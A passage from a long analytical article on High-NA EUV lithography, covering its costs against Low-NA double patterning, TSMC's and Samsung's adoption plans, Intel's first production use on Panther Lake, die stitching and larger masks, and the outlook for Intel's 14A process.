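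Counting only exposures, four-mask Low-NA patterning costs 1.6 times as much as High-NA. IBM's ratio for the whole process is higher, at 1.7 to 2.1, presumably because it includes the extra film deposition and etching. Double patterning also has extra steps, which would have to add more than half the cost of a Low-NA exposure for High-NA to be cheaper. In Patel and Koch's own model, double patterning is cheaper than High-NA, and they read IBM's data as confirming this.

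High-NA scanners cost roughly twice as much as Low-NA ones, so part of the 2.5 ratio probably reflects lower throughput or higher running costs. If faster machines brought the ratio below 2, High-NA would also be cheaper than double patterning. But Low-NA scanners are getting faster too. ASML expects them to process 330 wafers an hour by 2031, according to TrendForce's *Behind TSMC’s High-NA EUV Deferral* (2026).

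IBM's figures deserve some weight because IBM, like Intel and imec, wanted the industry to adopt High-NA at the 14A generation. A year later, IBM Research's *IBM demonstrates High NA EUV process capability* (2026) described clear progress towards manufacturing readiness and announced that Meli would discuss the remaining cost trade-offs.

IBM also found that a single High-NA exposure might miss the design target for tip-to-tip distance, the gap between the facing ends of two wires on the same track. This gap has to be small or it wastes space. SALELE makes the gaps well with a separate cut mask, while a single High-NA exposure has to print them together with the lines. The suggested remedy is a directional etch, which reshapes the pattern after exposure, but this adds a step, and the main attraction of single exposure is that it needs fewer steps.

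imec has since made progress on the problem. In September 2025 it reported lines at a 20 nm pitch with tip-to-tip gaps of 13 nm, printed in one High-NA exposure, according to Semiconductor Digest's *imec achieves new milestones in single patterning High NA EUV lithography*. That is a research result, and a production process would have to hold such gaps across billions of wires.

By 2025, Intel and SemiAnalysis agreed that High-NA was cheaper for a layer that would otherwise need three Low-NA exposures, as in Intel's best example. They still disagreed about how many such layers a chip has. Patel and Koch count three at 14A, out of roughly 100 layers in the process, so the saving is small compared with the cost of the chip. They weigh that saving against the risk of buying billions of dollars' worth of scanners too early.

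Phillips said High-NA is cost-effective if a chipmaker plans the process around it, but Intel later designed 14A to work without High-NA. This protects customers but gives up part of the benefit Phillips was counting on.

### TSMC's decision to wait

TSMC's A14 process is roughly equivalent to Intel's 14A, and in April 2025 both companies were aiming for volume production in 2028. TSMC chose to make A14 without High-NA. Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president at TSMC, said the company could move from its 2 nm process to A14 with a similar number of processing steps, and that it tries to add as few masks as possible in each generation (van Gerven (2025), in *TSMC skips high-NA for A14*).

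This is consistent with IBM's break-even point. Patel and Koch note that the three-exposure metal layer is specific to Intel and that TSMC may not use triple exposures at A14. If TSMC can make its finest layers with two exposures, High-NA would raise its costs while lowering Intel's.

Zhang said TSMC would adopt High-NA once it brought a "meaningful, measurable benefit", as quoted in Wccftech's *TSMC Maps Out A13 “1.3nm” & A12 “1.2nm” Nodes For 2029*. In May 2025 he had not yet found a compelling reason to use it for A14 or its enhanced versions, according to Reuters' *TSMC still evaluating ASML's 'High-NA' as Intel eyes future use* (2025).

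In April 2026 TSMC extended the wait through 2029. King and Wu report in *TSMC says ASML's latest chipmaking gear is too pricey to use* that Zhang called the scanners "very, very expensive". Ten of them, at about $410 million each, would take about 7% of the $56 billion that TSMC might invest that year, when it was also building factories abroad. TSMC's next process, A13, does not need a new kind of scanner because it is only a slightly smaller version of A14, reducing chip area by about 6%, or 3% in each direction.

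TSMC also has more to gain than its rivals from getting the most out of Low-NA. TrendForce cites an estimate that TSMC owned 56% of the world's installed EUV scanners in 2023. TSMC can also let others find the problems with High-NA first. Clarke suggests that Intel and Samsung, by paying for the early development of High-NA, could be helping TSMC adopt it later at a lower cost.

At TSMC's annual meeting in June 2026, a shareholder worried about the delay asked whether the company was overconfident and might repeat Intel's mistake. C.C. Wei, the chairman and chief executive, replied that TSMC had bought High-NA scanners but was keeping them out of production for now because of their cost, according to CNA's *魏哲家：台積有買High-NA EUV 暫未量產因成本高* (2026). The comparison with Intel is imperfect because Intel fell behind when it had no EUV at all, while TSMC has a working alternative and is already studying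 the new machines.

ASML (2026) announced in September that TSMC intends to use High-NA in volume production from 2030 and expects more layers to need it as transistors become more complex. van Gerven (2026), in *TSMC embraces high-NA EUV*, calls this a major shift after TSMC had played down the technology for years. The public commitment was new, but the timetable changed little, since TSMC had ruled out High-NA only through 2029.

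TSMC has not named the first process to use High-NA. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to start using High-NA EUV lithography in 2030* lists A10 and A11 as the most likely candidates. In 2023, SemiAnalysis forecast that High-NA would become competitive on cost at about that point. This supports the forecast, but TSMC says it is adopting High-NA because transistors are growing more complex, and it has not published a cost comparison.

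### Samsung and SK hynix

Memory chip makers may adopt High-NA before TSMC does. According to a second September announcement from ASML (2026), Samsung plans to use it by 2028 in volume production of DRAM, the main working memory in computers. It expects the finer resolution to simplify the process.

Young Seog Kang, a Samsung fellow who works on memory, had earlier raised concerns about the cost of High-NA and said chipmakers might prefer Low-NA double patterning, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung rep says High-NA EUV is good for logic fabrication*. Patel and colleagues argue that Samsung lost its lead in DRAM partly because it adopted Low-NA EUV too quickly, while its American rival Micron pulled ahead with older deep-ultraviolet scanners. High-NA is further off for Samsung's logic chips. Van Gerven's publication, Bits&Chips, reported in August 2026 that the company expects to introduce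 it at its 1 nm process.

SK hynix, the other large South Korean memory maker, was preparing to adopt High-NA as early as 2027, according to a Reuters report that TrendForce cites. However, ASML's announcement describes Samsung's plan as the first use of High-NA in DRAM volume production. If both accounts are right, SK hynix will either start volume production with High-NA later than 2027 or first use it for something other than volume production. In July 2026, LaPedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* still listed Samsung, SK hynix, Micron and TSMC as evaluating the technology.

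The industry remained cautious about High-NA. ASML recorded revenue from two High-NA systems in the first quarter of 2026, and it aimed to deliver at least 60 Low-NA scanners in the whole of that year.

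## High-NA in production: the EXE:5200B, Panther Lake and 14A

ASML built the EXE:5000 for development work and its successor, the EXE:5200B, for production. Intel completed acceptance testing of its first EXE:5200B in December 2025. In acceptance testing, engineers from both companies run the installed scanner and compare its performance with the contract specifications. They typically check how sharp and uniform the printed features are, how well the machine holds focus, how many wafers it processes per hour and how long it runs without a fault. To measure overlay, they print matching marks in two successive layers and measure the offset between them at many points across the wafer.

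### What changed in the EXE:5200B

The new scanner processes 175 wafers an hour at 50 mJ/cm², or about one every 21 seconds, compared with 33 seconds for the EXE:5000. A wafer has the area of 165 half fields, which leaves about an eighth of a second for each exposure, including the time the stages need to brake and turn. Much of the gain probably comes from a stronger light source, which delivers the same dose in less time, so the wafer can move faster under the slit.

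SemiWiki puts the EXE:5200B's overlay at 0.7 nm. ASML's engineers had specified 1.1 nm for the EXE:5000, but Intel was already reporting 0.6 nm between High-NA and Low-NA layers in early 2025. Since Intel's best published result is slightly better than 0.7 nm, that figure is probably what ASML expects every machine to maintain.

ASML also changed how the scanner stores wafers, to keep their temperature steadier. Warming a 300 mm silicon wafer by a thousandth of a degree widens it by about 0.8 nm, more than the overlay figure. The scanner can compensate for even expansion, but temperature drift between exposures is harder to correct.

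According to SemiWiki, Intel has cut certain layers from 40 process steps to fewer than 10. IBM's comparison of the two methods would put the number at about 20. The companies may define a step differently.

The EXE:5200B is faster, so it spreads its price over more wafers. This should bring the cost of a High-NA exposure closer to that of a Low-NA one, unless IBM's estimate of 2.5 times was already based on the higher speed.

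### First use on chips for sale

On 15 July 2026 ASML announced that Intel was using High-NA scanners to print some layers of some Panther Lake processors. Panther Lake is the code name of Intel's Core Ultra Series 3 laptop chips, which it makes on 18A. The layers are dual-qualified, meaning Intel has approved them for production on both High-NA and Low-NA scanners. ASML said yields matched on the two types of scanner.

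Intel declined to comment to Reuters, according to Cherney's *Intel turns to next-generation ASML tool to help make its laptop chips*. But it did reply to the analyst Ian Cutress, who had seen the Hillsboro scanner in April 2024 and asked whether these were only test chips. *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon* (Cutress, 2026) reports that Intel told him laptops containing the chips were on their way to customers.

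Dual qualification requires a separate High-NA mask for each layer, with its own optical corrections, because the High-NA optics are anamorphic. The finished layer must also be interchangeable with the Low-NA version, because the wafers go through the same later steps. Once Intel has shown that it is, the fab can send a batch to whichever scanner is free.

The announcement is good evidence that a High-NA scanner can work in a production line, but matched yield is a less demanding test than it may seem because only a few of the chip's many layers went through the new machines. Suppose that defects in one layer spoil 1% of chips. If High-NA doubled that share, the chip's yield would fall by only about one percentage point, which could easily go unnoticed amid the normal variation between batches. Intel can also inspect each layer separately, and presumably did so before approving the new version,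 but ASML's announcement contained no defect or yield figures.

18A does not need High-NA. Cutress sees Intel's use of it on Panther Lake as practice, so that staff and recipes are ready when a later process depends on the machines. Cutress adds that a spoiled 18A wafer would matter little while Intel was learning. ASML also said that production would provide data for improving the scanner's setup and uptime.

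That last point is doubtful, because Intel was short of wafers. In *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026), Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, and chief financial officer, Dave Zinsner, told investors on 23 July that demand exceeded supply, although 18A output had grown by more than 50% in one quarter. The shortage suggests another motive for using High-NA, since each layer moved to the new scanners frees time on a Low-NA machine. Intel's Naga Chandrasekaran said in ASML's release that qualifying High-NA on 18A was giving customers "increased output" from the company's existing tools.

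If spare capacity was part of the reason, outsiders can learn little from the decision about whether High-NA is cheaper. Intel had already paid for its scanners, so running one that would otherwise stand idle would add only the cost of masks, power, upkeep and labour, while a company considering another purchase has to count the full price. ASML gave no cost per wafer or per layer.

ASML did not say which scanner model prints the Panther Lake layers. Intel owned two EXE:5000s and at least one EXE:5200B by then, and Chandrasekaran referred only to an "existing fleet of tools". The number of layers and the share of Panther Lake chips made this way are also undisclosed. The work takes place in Oregon, not at Intel's large 18A factory in Arizona.

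### One million wafers

On 8 September 2026, at a lithography conference in Monterey, California, Intel and ASML announced that more than one million wafers had been processed with High-NA. The total covers early certification and testing of the scanners, research and development, and production of Panther Lake. The companies did not break it down by use, so it does not show how many wafers became chips for sale. Like the 2025 figure of 30,000, it may include repeat exposures.

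Reports differ on whether Intel alone exposed the million wafers. HotHardware's *Intel Foundry And ASML Pass 1 Million Wafers On High-NA EUV Lithography* treats the figure as a joint count for the two companies. Amir (2026), in *Intel says it has already passed a million High-NA EUV wafers*, attributes all of it to Intel and calls it about three-quarters of all High-NA wafers exposed. The announcement allows both readings, because its main passage on the million is about production at Intel but the line under the headline mentions both companies.

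In April 2026 ASML had put the total for all its customers at more than 500,000 wafers. If that total was close to 500,000 and the million is Intel's alone, Intel must have processed at least half a million wafers in under five months, or about 3,400 a day. In early 2025 Intel's two scanners averaged about 330 a day, based on the 30,000 wafers it reported for one quarter.

Such a jump is possible. At their rated speeds, two EXE:5000s and one EXE:5200B could expose about 9,500 wafers a day, so Intel would have needed a little over a third of their capacity. The start of production on Panther Lake would also explain why the scanners had become much busier. But part of the increase may come from a change in what ASML counts. The April figure covered customers' wafers, and a joint count in September could include wafers that ASML ran in its own tests.

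The share Amir gives implies a worldwide total of about 1.3 million wafers. The rest would have come from Samsung, TSMC, SK hynix and the laboratory in Veldhoven. In late 2025, according to Cutress, SK hynix became the first memory maker to install a commercial High-NA system.

Intel and ASML also said that overlay, throughput and availability were meeting Intel's expectations, and that products with High-NA layers performed at least as well as those with comparable Low-NA layers. They gave no numbers, so it is unclear whether the scanners have improved on the 85% reliability that Intel reported in February 2025.

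### Chips larger than the half field

Panther Lake did not test High-NA's main limitation, the half field. The processor combines several small dies (separate pieces of silicon) in one package, and the die Intel makes on 18A fits easily within High-NA's 26 × 16.5 mm field. Many AI processors use far larger dies, such as Nvidia's H100, which at 814 mm² nearly fills a Low-NA field and is almost twice the size of a High-NA one.

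Designers can plan around the limit by keeping each die within the half field and joining several in one package, though signals between dies generally use more energy than signals within one. Intel sells packaging technology for this purpose, including EMIB-T, which connects dies through small silicon bridges. Tan told investors in July that customers were very interested in EMIB-T and that Intel was preparing for them to increase production in 2027.

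A chipmaker can keep a large die in one piece by stitching together two exposures. A High-NA mask holds only half of a full-size chip, so each stitched layer needs two masks. The scanner prints one half of the layer with each mask, and any wire that crosses the seam has to line up. At a 20 nm pitch a wire is about 10 nm wide, so an error of 0.7 nm would offset its two parts by 7% of the width. Stray light from each exposure can also spill across the seam, where it adds to the dose from the other exposure and changes the size of the printed features. Mask makers have to correct both masks for this.

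Intel supports stitching in its process design kit (PDK), the set of rules, models and files that customers use to design chips for a process, so each customer doesn't have to work out alone what it can safely place near a seam. Stitching was still being researched in September 2026, when ASML's Jan van Schoot and Intel's Kimberly Pierce gave talks on it in Monterey. Van Schoot discussed what it requires of scanners and masks, and Pierce discussed its use in manufacturing.

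Stitching cuts the EXE:5000's listed throughput from 110 wafers an hour to 75, a loss of about a third. In 2025 Intel and ASML concluded from their overlay results that stitching carries no penalty, which may be true of alignment but is not true of throughput.

Larger masks would remove the need for a seam. Intel and ASML want to introduce masks of 6 × 12 inches, twice as long as the standard ones. The extra length lies in the scan direction and restores the full field:

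| Scanner and mask | Pattern on the mask | Reduction | Field on the wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-NA, 6 × 6 inches | 104 × 132 mm | 4 × and 4 × | 26 × 33 mm |
| High-NA, 6 × 6 inches | 104 × 132 mm | 4 × and 8 × | 26 × 16.5 mm |
| High-NA, 6 × 12 inches | 104 × 264 mm | 4 × and 8 × | 26 × 33 mm |

Intel estimates that the larger masks would raise productivity by 23–50%. The upper end is close to the 47% gain between the EXE:5000's listed speeds of 75 and 110 wafers an hour. The lower end may apply to chips that need no stitching, which would still benefit because the scanner could expose a full field in one long scan and its stages would brake and turn half as often.

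The obstacle to the larger format is still the mask equipment, which many companies would have to replace at about the same time. The scanner's mask stage would also have to accelerate a plate twice as long. Intel has promoted the larger format for more than three years and is working on standards with mask makers, automation suppliers, materials companies and design software developers. In their September announcement, neither Intel nor ASML gave a date for the change, and both presented six-inch masks, with or without stitching, as the way to use High-NA for now.

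### Where 14A stands

In 2025 the future of 14A was in doubt. Intel had warned that it would need commitments from outside customers to continue developing its most advanced processes. That September, Zinsner said he was fairly confident that enough demand would appear, and Intel expected to decide in 2026 whether to proceed (van Gerven, 2025, *Intel sees go-no-go moment for 14A node in 2026*). Zinsner also said that Intel "expects to use" High-NA for 14A.

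The tone had already begun to change by early 2026. Bits&Chips' *Intel exudes optimism about 14A node* concluded from Tan's comments that Intel was unlikely to abandon the process. It also noted that Intel was basing its 14A investments on its own products' needs, so a large outside order would force Intel to find more equipment quickly.

In July 2026 Tan told investors that Intel had decided in the second quarter to "fully commit" to high-volume production of 14A in 2028. Risk production of Intel's own products is due in the second half of 2027. Intel gave the same years in April 2025. Tan attributed the commitment to progress with outside customers and higher demand for Intel's own chips, but he named no outside customer for 14A in his prepared remarks.

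Growing demand for Intel's own chips may have mattered more, because a company that can sell more chips than it makes has less need of an outside customer to justify its next process. Outside customers brought Intel's foundry business $293 million in the second quarter, about 5% of its $5.8 billion revenue. Most of the unit's revenue comes from making Intel's own products. Intel was also running out of manufacturing capacity. *Intel's fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) recounts that Intel had cancelled factories in three countries before the shortage began. In October Tan was still "disappointed" that Intel could not meet demand (Martin, 2026, *Intel's CEO Is 'Disappointed' It Couldn't Meet 'Strong' CPU Demand*).

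14A's technical development appears to be going well. Tan said that its defect density, the number of flaws per unit area of wafer, and its transistor performance were both ahead of 18A at the same stage. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected* reports that Zinsner later said Intel had not seen such performance since its 22 nm process, which entered production more than a decade ago. Both statements compare 14A with Intel's earlier processes, which include the long-delayed 10 nm, and Intel has not published the defect counts.

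The design kit matters to customers as much as the defect rate. Intel had finished version 0.5 of the 14A kit by July and planned to release version 0.9 in October. Early versions let customers estimate how a chip would perform, and a version close to 1.0 is stable enough for detailed design. James reports that customers were likely to make firm decisions between the second half of 2026 and the first half of 2027, which fits that timetable.

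Intel's commitment to 14A is firmer than its commitment to High-NA. Tan and Zinsner did not mention the scanners in their July remarks, and Patel and Koch's 2025 estimate that three layers would use them came from outside Intel. In its July release, ASML described "flexibility" to include High-NA in future processes according to customers' needs, and Intel has a Low-NA alternative for 14A.

Intel's factory plans nevertheless suggest wider use. In a post on 21 October 2026, Chandrasekaran wrote that the company had brought High-NA into high-volume manufacturing and had begun installing production tools at Fab 62, a new factory in Arizona. Fab 62 is on track for mass production by late 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs production tools at Fab 62 in Arizona*. Intel also plans to increase production of 14A that year.

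On 4 December, Shilov (2026) reported in *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals* that some foundry customers were considering prepaying for capacity or buying shares in Intel to secure future production. Either would be stronger evidence of demand than expressions of interest, but the customers had not yet committed.
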